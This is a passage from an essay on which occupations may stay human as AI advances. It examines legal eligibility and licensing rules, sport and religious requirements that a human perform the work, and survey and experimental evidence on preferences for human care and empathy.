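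The opposition wanted the court to enforce the safeguards for appointing ministers. The majority found that the safeguards could not apply because there was no minister. It also found that it could not review the provisions, because they concerned only the prime minister and so were not general rules. The decrees therefore remain in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). Diella keeps its title despite the eligibility rule, but it has no legal power. Its influence over public contracts depends on how closely officials check its output, and, as in arbitration, that supervision may be only nominal.

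There is also an argument, separate from the law, that people will always have political work to do. Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, imagines machines that are better than people at everything and pursue goals people have given them. Suppose a society tells its machines in 2035 to maximise human welfare, but by 2050 its citizens care about animals as much as about themselves. Machines built around the old goal can't settle whether to replace it, so people have to find out what the machines are doing, argue about what they themselves now want and change the instructions.

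Francois seems right that somebody has to say what people want, and that a machine can't settle this by being clever. But it doesn't follow that members of parliament must be human. Citizens could vote directly on the goals while machines informed them, drafted the laws and carried them out. His argument is therefore a stronger case for keeping human voters than for keeping human politicians. He also assumes an inclusive society, and expects there to be less of this work where a small elite controls the machines.

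### Therapists, doctors and solicitors

Licensing is where lawmakers have been most active, and they have moved in both directions.

In August 2025, Illinois reserved therapy for humans with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy to the public or advertise it, and a company that offers it through AI alone risks a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative tasks, such as scheduling, and may let it draft a treatment plan if they review and approve the plan. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients.

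The act therefore lets machines do some of a therapist's tasks, allows others under supervision, and bars machines from the conversation with the client, which is most of what clients think of as therapy. It also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Someone without a licence may listen to a person's troubles as a peer, but it is less clear how the act applies to a general-purpose chatbot that people confide in.

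Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system asks patients about their health and, if nothing in their answers is worrying, sends the renewal to a pharmacy without a doctor signing it. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances such as strong painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could act alone.

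Under this design, doctors check the machine closely while its reliability is in doubt and then stop. This is more honest than requiring a permanent signature, which could become nominal supervision if doctors sign renewals without really reviewing them. The machine's authority is still narrow, because a human clinician makes the original decision to prescribe the drug and difficult cases go back to a doctor.

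In May 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, from the first reminder to the documents for a hearing. It needs the client's approval before taking any step. The SRA noted that the system would not suggest case law, which language models had a reputation for inventing.

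The SRA can authorise firms as well as individual solicitors, and in this case the licence belongs to a company. The SRA still holds named solicitors accountable for what the system produces, so the company's licence does not let a machine practise law without a human being responsible. These solicitors could be doing careful work or almost none, and the client might not be able to tell which.

Neither permission comes close to automating an occupation. Renewing a prescription is one of a doctor's simpler tasks, and chasing small debts is routine work for a solicitor. The permissions still matter because they show that a profession's monopoly can end one task at a time, without anyone having to decide whether a machine may be a doctor or a solicitor.

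### How hard each rule is to change

Some of these rules would be much easier to change than others. The table starts with the easiest.

| Post or work | What limits the machine | What it would take to change this |
|---|---|---|
| Small debt claims in England | The terms of the firm's authorisation | A decision by the regulator |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | State rules on medical practice | A temporary agreement with a state office, or a permanent change in the rules |
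| Therapy in Illinois | A state statute | A new statute |
| US federal juror | A federal statute, with the Constitution behind it | An act of Congress, if the courts accept the result |
| Albanian minister | The constitution | A two-thirds majority in parliament |
| US senator | The Constitution | Two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states |

Legal barriers to AI can be easier to remove for one job than for another of the same kind. Therapy and prescribing are both licensed health care, but Illinois bans AI therapy through a statute that no regulator can waive, so officials who wanted to allow it would have to persuade the legislature. In Utah, a 2024 law lets a state office relax some rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, and the state could use it to allow AI prescribing by agreement with the company.

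Congress could amend section 1865 by an ordinary vote to make software eligible for jury service, but the Constitution may still require human jurors in criminal cases. The Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to an impartial jury, and the Supreme Court has held that a jury must meet some minimum requirements. In 1978, for example, it ruled that five people were too few for a criminal trial. A defendant convicted by software would certainly argue that it wasn't a jury, and the argument would have a good chance of succeeding.

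DW interprets Article 100 of Albania's constitution as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person. If that is right, making an AI a real minister would require a constitutional amendment, which according to Manila Bulletin takes a two-thirds majority in parliament, or 93 votes. In 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama's party could pass most legislation alone but had fewer than 93 seats.

A forecaster can use the difficulty of changing a rule to estimate how long people will keep the post, but they may lose the work much sooner. The US Constitution's requirements for senators are about as hard to change as any rule in the table, yet they would not stop Miller from winning a seat and voting as VIC advised. Utah's rules on prescribing were easy to relax, and a machine there gained the authority to renew a prescription without a human signature.

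The law can also become stricter as machines improve. Illinois had no need to ban AI therapy until AI could hold a convincing conversation. Legislators acted after companies began to offer AI services that people might accept in place of a therapist, and they may do the same for other professions once machines can compete with human workers.

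## Athletes, performers and clergy

No statute stops anyone from building a robot that runs, plays chess or leads prayers. If people keep these jobs, it will be because of a constitutive requirement, meaning that having a human do the job is part of what defines it. That requirement is now being tested in sport and games. Computers have been able to beat the best chess players for almost thirty years, and in 2026 robots began to run faster than any human ever has.

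### Chess after the machines won

In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a six-game match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Kasparov later wrote that he had wondered whether professional tournaments, sponsors and press coverage would survive once people thought the best player was a machine. His answer was "centaur chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team, and for some years such teams beat computers playing alone. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program DeepMind had trained by having it play itself for a day, beat the strongest existing chess program in a 100-game match without losing a game. A human partner probably adds nothing at that level.

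Ordinary chess between humans did very well. Chess.com, the largest chess site, had about 100 million registered accounts at the end of 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025, though many are dormant. The pandemic and a popular television drama brought in many of the newcomers, so the growth shouldn't be credited to computers, but computers clearly didn't stop people from playing. Prize money at the very top hasn't grown in the same way. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, compared with about $3 million when Kasparov played Anatoly Karpov in 1990, before adjusting for inflation. It would be rash to blame Deep Blue for this, because chess has always depended on finding willing sponsors.

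Computers have changed how people work at chess. Players prepare with them, and broadcasters show a computer's evaluation of each move, so an amateur watching at home often knows that a grandmaster has blundered before the grandmaster does. But a player who consults a computer during the game is cheating, which is a sign that the human is part of the service. A grandmaster who copies a program's moves hasn't played the game that spectators came to watch, even if every move is an improvement, whereas an accountant who uses software has still done the tax return, and probably done it better.

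### Robots that outrun people

A humanoid robot that covers the same road as a human runner on two legs is a closer rival to human athletes than a chess program or a motorcycle is. The chess program has no body, and the motorcycle does something different from a sprinter.

Beijing held its first half marathon for humans and humanoid robots in April 2025. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, reports that 21 robots started and six finished. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), all six took more than two and a half hours, and most of the robots needed operators to guide them throughout.

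A year later, more than 100 teams entered. The winner, a robot from the electronics company Honor, found its own way round the course and finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. The Ugandan runner Jacob Kiplimo had set the men's world record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon the month before. Honor's robots took the first three places, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026).

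Robots then beat Usain Bolt's 100 metres record of 9.58 seconds in August, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. One robot ran 9.39 seconds in the preliminary rounds and another ran 9.32 two hours later, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots beat men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds. The best time at the first games, a year earlier, was over 12 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026).

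There is no sign so far that the robots have left human runners with fewer races, less prize money or fewer spectators. A few months is too short a time to be sure, and the robots' novelty may have drawn extra attention to both human and robot races. In August, four months after a robot had beaten Kiplimo's time by almost seven minutes, Global Times still described his time as the human world record, and nobody seems to have thought that the robot had taken the title from him.

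The rules of athletics effectively excluded machines long before robots could run, because they prohibit much smaller kinds of help than a motor. In 2021 Derara Hurisa finished first in the Vienna marathon but lost the title because the soles of his shoes were a centimetre too thick.

### Players and officials

Machines have, however, replaced some officials in the same sports. In 2025 Wimbledon replaced its line judges, who had called balls in or out for 147 years, with cameras and recorded voices. The tournament had employed about 300 of them the year before. Some spectators missed the uniforms, but the matches counted as before.

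That first summer, an operator mistakenly switched the new system off on one side of the net during a Centre Court match, and it missed several calls. The chair umpire ordered the players to replay a point that one of them should have won. Wimbledon then removed operators' ability to turn the system off during a match. It didn't bring back the line judges, which suggests that the organisers saw the mistake as an engineering problem rather than proof that tennis needs people to watch the lines.

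Major League Baseball has gone less far. A human umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but since the 2026 season the batter, pitcher or catcher has been able to appeal immediately to a camera system, whose decision is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. The league had also tried full automation in the minor leagues, where players generally preferred the challenge system. One reason is that some catchers are good at catching a pitch so that it looks like a strike, and full automation would make that skill useless. The players' preference is about how baseball is played, and it protects the umpire's job only as a side effect.

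A machine can do a tennis line judge's job but not a player's. A line judge establishes whether the ball landed in, and where it landed doesn't depend on who was watching, so we can define a good call without mentioning who makes it. We can't define a win that way, because winning the women's final means being the woman who beat all the others. A ball machine that reproduced every one of the winner's shots still wouldn't be the champion.

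An official's call also settles the point, even when it is wrong: a batter whom the umpire wrongly calls out is still out. But the organisers gave umpires that authority to get accurate and final decisions, and they can give it to a camera for the same reason. Spectators would have lost very little if Wimbledon had secretly fed the cameras' calls to its line judges through earpieces, whereas the tournament would have to cancel the result if a finalist turned out to be a robot in disguise.

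Gymnastics judges score a routine's artistry, and it is much less clear than with a line call that a right answer exists apart from what human judges think. A camera can measure the angle of a leg, but whether it could replace the judges who score artistry depends on whether artistry is a pattern in the movement or an effect on the people watching.

### What only a priest can do

Similarly, some of a Catholic priest's work counts only because a priest does it, while someone else might achieve the purpose of the rest.

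The Catholic Church's Code of Canon Law restricts who can perform the sacraments, the rites through which Catholics believe God gives grace. Only a validly ordained priest can celebrate the Eucharist or absolve a penitent in confession, and he also needs the Church's permission to give absolution. Only a baptised man can become a priest, so a robot would be ineligible even if it knew every word of the rite. In an emergency, however, any person may baptise, even one who isn't a Christian, as long as they intend to do what the Church does. A machine would then be excluded only if it isn't a person or can't form that intention.

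An unusual case in Detroit shows how little the validity of a priest's work depends on his competence. In 2020 Matthew Hood, who had been a priest for three years, watched a video of his own baptism and heard the deacon say "we baptize" instead of "I baptize". The Vatican had just ruled that this wording made a baptism invalid, which meant that Hood's ordination was invalid too, as were the Masses he had celebrated and the absolutions he had given. His parishioners had noticed nothing, because his work looked the same as any other priest's. The baptisms he had performed still counted, since anyone can baptise. The Church then baptised and ordained him properly.

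A legislature can change who counts as a juror, but the Catholic Church doesn't believe it has the authority to redesign its sacraments. In 1994 Pope John Paul II declared that it had no authority to ordain women. A church that believes it can't ordain a baptised woman is unlikely to ordain a machine. People who believe they lack the authority to change a rule will change it much more slowly than people who merely dislike the change, even if those outside the faith regard it as a human rule that could be rewritten.

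Canon law lets only a priest or deacon give the homily, the sermon during Mass, but it doesn't say who must write it. So when Pope Leo XIV spoke to the priests of Rome in February 2026, he could only urge them to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He gave two reasons (Leo XIV, 2026, *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*). The first was that the brain, like a muscle, weakens without use, which would apply equally to a lawyer or a student. The second was that a true homily shares the preacher's own faith, and that "AI will never be able to share the faith". He said parishioners want to see what their priest has experienced.

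This second reason makes the human speaker part of the homily, much as experience of illness is part of what a peer supporter offers. But a priest who reads out a sermon that another priest wrote, or that he no longer believes, isn't sharing his own faith either. Catholics may find such a sermon disappointing, but they still count it as a sermon. Sharing one's faith therefore seems to make a homily good, whereas an absolution requires ordination to count as one at all.

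The Vatican's more formal statements are more about society at large than about worship. In January 2025 two of its departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. According to the commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading*, the note holds that no algorithm can replace human discernment, and it covers education, health care, labour, social relations and war. The commentary says that the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, issued in May 2026, has greater authority because it carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching. In it, Leo XIV (2026) discusses AI under a heading that calls it a valuable tool requiring vigilance. The encyclical's headings range from unemployment to weapons, and none mentions priests or the sacraments. The Church had little reason to forbid robot confessors in a document about society, because its own law already rules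 them out.

Catholics have been much more willing to use machines for teaching. USCCB's *Pope Leo XIV urges Catholic technologists to spread the Gospel with AI* (2025) describes a forum in Rome where about half the participants attended a workshop on using AI for evangelisation. One participant said that AI was starting to help impart the truth of the faith, but that the faith also had a "pastoral, human dimension". Participants repeatedly worried about how to get people from Catholic content on a screen into parish life.

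Baptists also ordain ministers, but in most Baptist churches ordination recognises a person's calling and gives them no power that other believers lack. A church can usually ask any suitable member to preside at communion, so there is no rule like the Catholic one on absolution to exclude a machine. The machine would still have to be a member, though, and Baptist churches admit people who profess a faith of their own. Something that can recite a belief without holding it would not qualify, for nearly the reason Leo gave about homilies. But each Baptist congregation governs itself, so one that came to a different view of machines could act on it without outside approval.

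In Judaism, the requirement for humans applies to the congregation. A synagogue service doesn't need a rabbi, but some of the prayers need a quorum of ten adult Jews (ten men, in Orthodox communities), and robots wouldn't count towards it.

### The robot-preacher experiments

Even if preaching doesn't strictly need a human, it may go worse without one. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) ran three studies for *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, all before ChatGPT made machine-written sermons easy to produce. They theorize that people adopt a belief more readily from someone who visibly makes sacrifices for it. A priest can show sincerity through celibacy or fasting, which a robot can't do because it has nothing to give up.

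The researchers carried out the first study at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto that had introduced a robot preacher called Mindar in 2019. Mindar preached in one building and a human preached in the building next door. Over six weeks, the researchers surveyed people as they left, paid them 1,000 yen each (about $8) and invited them to give some of it to the temple. They excluded visitors who had come specially to see the robot, which left 398 people. Of those who heard the human, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who heard Mindar.

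Visitors chose which building to enter, and the two audiences differed. For example, 62% of the human preacher's audience believed in God, compared with 39% of Mindar's. The difference in giving remained after the researchers adjusted for belief and earlier donations. But the sermons also differed, and statistical adjustment can't correct for that. Mindar gave the same 25-minute performance every time, with special effects.

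In the second study, 239 visitors to a Taoist temple in Singapore heard the same sermon, word for word, from either a robot or a human. Those who heard the robot gave less of their S$5 payment to the temple and were less willing to hand out its flyers. They were also slightly less inclined to pass on the message, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. On a five-point scale, they rated the preacher's credibility 1.15 points lower and the temple's 0.8 points lower.

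This is the best of the three designs, but it is weaker than it looks. Because the temple switched preachers by the day, the researchers randomised days rather than individual visitors, and a two-week study has only about fourteen days. A few unusual days could have produced part of the difference.

In the third study, 274 Christians read a sermon online. One of the researchers had written it, but some participants believed that an AI program had. They imagined hearing it at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.41 among those who thought a human had written the sermon and 5.41 among those who thought an AI had. Ratings of the author's credibility fell much further, from 7.55 to 4.40. Since everyone read the same words, the label alone caused these differences, although what people imagine feeling in church may not match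 what they would feel there.

Participants' views about minds accounted for most of the effect in this last study. They thought the AI author had less capacity to think and feel, and those who thought so found it less credible and less likeable. This affects how we classify the job, since people who trust a preacher less because they think it has no mind might trust it more if they changed their opinion about machine minds. Opinion made no such difference to the absolutions in Detroit, which were invalid even though everyone involved believed that the man giving them was a priest.

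The differences were also modest. About two-thirds of Mindar's audience still gave money to the temple. Jackson and colleagues suggest that automated religion could contribute to religious decline. Their results are consistent with that, but a temple that couldn't find a human preacher might reasonably prefer the robot to having no sermon.

### Could people come to accept a machine?

The constitutive claim, that a machine's version is a different service, rests on what people now count as a race, a concert or a confession, and people can change their minds about that. Audiences who grow up with machine performers might treat a machine's concert as the same service. A status that depends on collective acceptance, like that of Searle's banknote, can pass to a machine once enough people accept the machine as having it. On this view, the distinction is a habit that could disappear within a generation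 or two.

Recorded music looks like a precedent for audiences accepting a machine substitute and performers losing work as a result. In 1906 the American bandleader John Philip Sousa warned in his essay *The Menace of Mechanical Music* that machines would replace live playing and the skill behind it. Today people who play a recording readily say that they listened to Beethoven. When sound films arrived in the late 1920s, American cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films, and few cinemagoers demanded them back.

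But a recording of a pianist still has a human performer, even though listeners have learned to do without the performer's presence. Hatsune Miku, an animated Japanese character whose voice comes from singing software, is closer to a performer who isn't human. Fans have bought tickets to her concerts since 2009, knowing that she isn't a real person. People write her songs, a human band often plays behind the screen, and the software's makers built her voice from recordings of an actress. Still, the figure on stage isn't human, and the crowd calls the event a concert, so a concert does not seem to require a human singer by definition. Many people strongly prefer one, which gives singers work, but that preference is less permanent than a requirement would be.

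Sport can resist the objection better. Suppose that everyone came to accept robots as athletes and the Olympics let them into the 100 metres. Robots would win every medal, and people who wanted to know who was the fastest human would need a separate race. They would probably hold one, because sport already has many competitions designed to exclude better performers. Boxing has weight classes, and there are separate events for women and for juniors. Flyweight boxing continues even though heavyweights can beat flyweights. As long as anyone wants to compare humans with one another, there will be a contest that only humans can win, even if people accept robots in other races.

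Whether a machine could administer a sacrament depends on who has to accept it. A new church could declare that its machines give absolution, and its members might be satisfied. Catholics would still consider that absolution invalid, because they don't think validity comes from the congregation's agreement. To accept it, they would have to change their beliefs about God and the priesthood, not just get used to robots.

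Machines can take work from people even when nobody accepts the machine version as the same thing. Nobody in the nineteenth century mistook a photograph for a painted miniature, but most sitters wanted a likeness more than a painting, and miniature painters lost most of their trade once cameras could supply one cheaply. Catholics could similarly go on believing that only a priest can absolve them, yet take their troubles to a chatbot and go to confession less often. Human athletes might also lose viewers who come to find robot races more exciting.

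Jackson and colleagues offer some evidence on who would make that switch. People who tended to see robots as humanlike found robot preachers more credible than others did, but still less credible than human preachers. Familiarity may therefore narrow the gap without closing it. In Kyoto, the difference in donations was largest among visitors who thought highly of human preachers. Among those who found human preachers less credible, the robot had no detectable effect on whether they gave.

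## Care work and the preference for human workers

Care work has no equivalent of the Catholic Church's exact rules on which acts need a priest. A patient washed by a machine is just as clean, but many people who would let a machine do their tax return don't want one looking after their mother. Laws protect some care jobs, such as therapy in Illinois, but legislatures can repeal them. If people still do most care work once machines can do it well, the main reason will be that patients and parents prefer a human, or that the public thinks a machine ought not to do it.

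### What patients and parents pay for

Care is the hardest case to classify because it combines several services that customers can't easily buy separately. A nurse who helps an old man wash supports some of his weight and checks his skin for sores. She may also be the only person he talks to that morning. One wage covers all of this, so it doesn't measure how much he values her company.

The table splits the work into parts and gives the likely reason for wanting a human in each.

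| Part of the work | Nurse | Childminder | Why the customer wants a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical help | Lifting and washing a patient | Feeding a baby, changing nappies | For the result |
| Skill | Spotting an infection early | Judging whether a fall needs a doctor | For the result |
| Attention | Noticing that a patient is in pain | Watching a toddler near the stairs | Mostly for the result |
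| Being cared for by someone | Sitting with a dying patient | Being a person the child knows and loves | At least partly for the person |

A machine that lifted patients more safely or detected more infections would be an improvement for almost everyone. Some patients would probably prefer a machine's help with the most intimate tasks, such as using the toilet, because nobody would see them.

It is less clear whether patients who want attention should prefer a human. A sensor can monitor a patient's breathing all night, which a nurse with a full ward cannot do, so a patient who wants attention for safety should prefer the sensor. But a nurse's attention is comforting partly because she comes despite having other things to do.

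Susskind's affective empathy matters in the last part of the work. If a dying woman wants somebody with her, that part of her care has a constitutive requirement for a human, although the tasks around it do not.

Childcare adds two complications. The parent chooses and pays for the care but the child receives it, so the parent's preference is a judgment about what is good for someone else. Having a human carer may also affect how the child develops. Small children learn to talk and to trust people by spending time with people, and nobody knows how a child would turn out after years with a capable robot. Few parents will want to be the first to try it, but if such children did well, parents would lose one of their reasons for insisting on a human.

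Machines could take over every part of care work except keeping patients company. If machines did the lifting and washing in a hospital, nurses could spend the time saved talking to patients, or the hospital could employ fewer nurses. Patients have rarely had to pay for conversation alone, and it is unclear how many would.

### Where the public draws the line

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, tried to find out how much of the public's resistance to automation would disappear if machines were good enough. They collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations from a US sample that matched the census on basic demographics. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 adults each rated a sample of the occupations twice. They first considered AI as it was, then imagined AI that did the job better than people and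 at a lower cost.

The public supported automating 30% of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58% when the AI was described as better and cheaper. The people who changed their minds had evidently been worried about how well the AI would perform, since only its performance and price differed between the descriptions.

Friis and Riley also built a 1-to-7 scale of moral repugnance to measure the belief that using AI for a job is wrong whatever the benefits. Clergy scored highest at 5.91, followed by childcare workers at 5.86. Marriage and family therapists scored 5.64, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52. At the low end, file clerks scored 2.17 and switchboard operators 2.52. Friis and Riley classify 12% of the occupations, roughly 110, as off limits because the public finds automating them morally repugnant.

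The figures work out at about 25 ratings per occupation. That is enough to show that people object far more to robot priests and robot childminders than to robot filing clerks, but not enough to establish the exact order, such as whether priests rank above childminders.

People would automate 58% of occupations and regard 12% as off limits. For the remaining 30% or so, the public didn't support automation even if machines were better, although the moral objection was weaker. SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) gives nuclear reactor operators, sports medicine physicians and bakers as examples of jobs that people hesitated to automate. Bakers and reactor operators are probably on the list for different reasons. Some respondents may want bread made by a person, while others may not have believed that a machine could be trusted with a reactor.

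That doubt also applies to childcare. The survey told people to imagine AI that was better than a human at the job, but someone who thinks a loving person is part of good childcare can't imagine this. A respondent who privately doubted the machine's safety would look the same in the results as one who objected on principle, so the 12% may include people whom a long and visible safety record would eventually persuade. The figure could also be too low. Riley, one of the two researchers, warns that people may be less comfortable with automation once it starts happening.

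The survey is better evidence of a moral objection than of a customer's preference. Respondents had to say what they would support, but not how much more they would pay for a human. Someone with no children could oppose robot childminders without giving anything up.

Surveys also tend to combine different kinds of care into a single item. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) included a robot that looks after an elderly parent, providing both company and help with personal hygiene. Its average rating was 2.82, close to the 2.73 for AI that makes hiring decisions without human review and well below the 3.64 for AI that evaluates employees and decides on promotions. Respondents could not give separate ratings if they would welcome help with bathing but hated the idea of a machine as their father's only companion.

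### When the choice has consequences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which people show through choices that have real consequences. The two can differ a lot, and the best evidence of revealed preferences about AI comes from job interviews.

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran an experiment with a company that recruits for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the experiment randomised 67,056 eligible applications. One group of applicants spoke to a human recruiter, another spoke to an AI voice agent that said at the start that it was an AI, and a third could choose between the two. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision, and the applicants knew this.

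Of the applicants who had a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Only 5% of applicants ended an interview because they were unwilling to talk to a machine. Compared with applicants interviewed by a human, those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but they rated its stress and comfort about the same and were almost equally likely to recommend the company to a friend. They were also less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0%).

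AI interviews led to job offers for 9.73% of applicants, compared with 8.70% for human interviews, although the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. A revised 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human ones.

The 78% of applicants who chose the AI interviewer may have done so for reasons other than a liking for machines. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes the choice as strategic, with applicants picking the interviewer they expect will make them look stronger. Those who chose the AI did have lower language and analytical scores. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as another possible reason, since applicants could book interviews with the AI sooner.

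All of these motives concern getting a job, and most applicants readily gave up the human conversation when a human still made the decision. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the parts of care that people want for the result, such as answering a patient's routine questions or taking a medical history. It provides very little evidence about sitting with the dying, which isn't done to get a further result.

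### Empathy with a label on it

Experiments on written empathy are closer to care work. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) asked people to imagine painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Participants then picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI" and read a sympathetic message that actually came from that source. In the first study, the humans were undergraduate research assistants and the AI was ChatGPT-4o.

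The 152 participants in that study chose the human deck 57% of the time, but they rated the AI's messages higher, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, and thought more effort had gone into them. A second study with 196 students gave nearly the same results. In a third, the human messages came from crisis responders or had been selected for their quality. The AI's lead in ratings fell to about 0.2 points, and the 195 participants chose the human 62% of the time. A fourth study used situations from the participants' own lives, and Wenger and colleagues report the same general pattern across all four.

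This is a preference for a human in the strict sense, because people chose to have the message come from a person even though they rated the AI's messages higher. They also had 16 to 20 turns in each of the first three studies to learn that they liked the AI's messages better.

This preference is weak, though, given that people with no preference would have chosen the human half the time. Judging by how many participants rated at least one AI message, only 18 of the 543 people in the first three studies never chose the AI. Curiosity probably explains some of this, since participants could try the other deck without penalty, but people who firmly objected to machine sympathy would presumably not have chosen it even once.

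Other experiments keep the text the same and change only what readers believe about its source. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, readers found advice less empathetic and less reliable when it was labelled as coming from an AI. Each difference was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, which is small. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

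Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI fared no better than advice from an AI alone. This counts against the hope that carers will keep their value by working with machines. According to SUFE, 94% of Friis and Riley's respondents favoured using AI to help human workers. People may approve of such help in general and still think less of a doctor's message when they learn that AI helped write it.

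*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* varied both who wrote the replies to medical questions and who readers were told had written them. Readers rated a chatbot's replies as more empathetic than physicians' (3.25 against 2.60), and they rated any reply higher if they thought a physician had written it. The two effects were independent, so readers gave the highest ratings to chatbot replies attributed to a physician.

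People therefore respond less well to a message labelled as AI, but better writing can make up for this. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an earlier experiment in which people felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both were accurately labelled. However, these studies tested only short written messages, which are the easiest part of care for a language model and the part a tired nurse does worst. They did not test physical comfort or care that continues from one day to the next.

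### Prints, games and coffee

The economist Alex Imas thinks the preference for humans is strong enough to support a large "relational sector" of the economy, made up of goods and services whose value depends partly on being provided by a human. In *What will be scarce?*, he includes nurses, therapists, childcare workers, teachers and clergy in this sector.

Some of Imas's evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. The prints varied in how much AI had been involved in making them and in whether they were the only copy or one of many. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of human-made work but 21% to the value of AI-made work. Imas's explanation is that people think of anything an AI made as easy to reproduce, even when they know that only one copy exists.

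These figures compare one copy with many copies of the same kind of work, so they don't mean that buyers paid 44% more for human art. Imas connects them to earlier experiments with Kristof Madarasz, in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product after learning that others would be randomly excluded from having it. On this account, people enjoy a unique work partly because nobody else can own it.

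Exclusivity may well explain the price of paintings and expensive suits, but it doesn't fit care, because a patient doesn't value his nurse for being unavailable to other patients. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) finds more promising motives in earlier research on art. People value the effort behind a work, its connection to a real maker and the experience they attribute to a human mind. A patient could value a nurse for all of these reasons. Her time is also limited in a way that a chatbot's isn't, so spending it on him is a small sacrifice that a robot preacher can't make.

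The preference doesn't extend to everything people make. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, then sold the games to other participants. Across three studies with 1,025 people, games that an AI designed alone did better than games by human designers, including professional creatives. Telling buyers that a human had designed a game did not make them willing to pay more for it. Players may care mainly about whether a game is fun, and they never meet the designer.

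Imas also points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Its chief executive said customers were staying longer because of handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats. This evidence is more persuasive than a survey because the company is spending money on the change. But extra staff also shorten queues, and better seats don't depend on having human baristas.

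### What workers and users would hand over

Carers have their own preferences about which parts of the job to keep. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked US workers how much they wanted AI agents to automate tasks in their own occupations and how much human involvement they wanted to keep, covering 844 tasks in total. Workers welcomed automation of some tasks, often because it would free time for more valuable work. Workers in only a few occupations thought human involvement was essential.

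*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and that for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts considered technically necessary. Strikingly few workers said that nobody could replace them, even though they have an obvious interest in saying so. The study is less informative about nurses than about office workers, because an AI agent is software and can't turn a patient over in bed.

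Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who already used AI how much of various everyday tasks they would hand over to it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area on a scale from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Travel had the highest average rating, at 2.40. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51, well below medicine and physical health at 1.95.

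People were far more likely to refuse AI entirely for emotional support than for anything else (32% of cases, compared with 10% for travel). Support for complete automation was about as low for medicine (10%) and workplace tasks (11%) as for emotional support (10%). Emotional support therefore stands out because a large minority want no AI at all, though the remaining two-thirds would accept at least a little help from it.

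In about 92% of their comments, people who would accept AI help with emotional distress asked for support or collaboration rather than a replacement for a human. One wanted "a sounding board". This fits the idea that people want a human for one part of care and are flexible about the rest. But the survey didn't cover childcare or help with washing, and its respondents were unusually familiar with AI.

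### Will the preference last?

Some of this preference will probably fade. In Friis and Riley's survey, nearly half of the jobs that people would automate with better AI were ones they had refused to automate with existing AI. Experience with AI may soften attitudes further. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate more of it, even after adjusting for how much they trusted the AI. The difference was small, about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, and people who already liked automation may have been more likely to try AI in the first place. Laine Perfas (2026) reports in *When lonely hearts turn to AI* that the use of chatbots for company was surging by November 2026.

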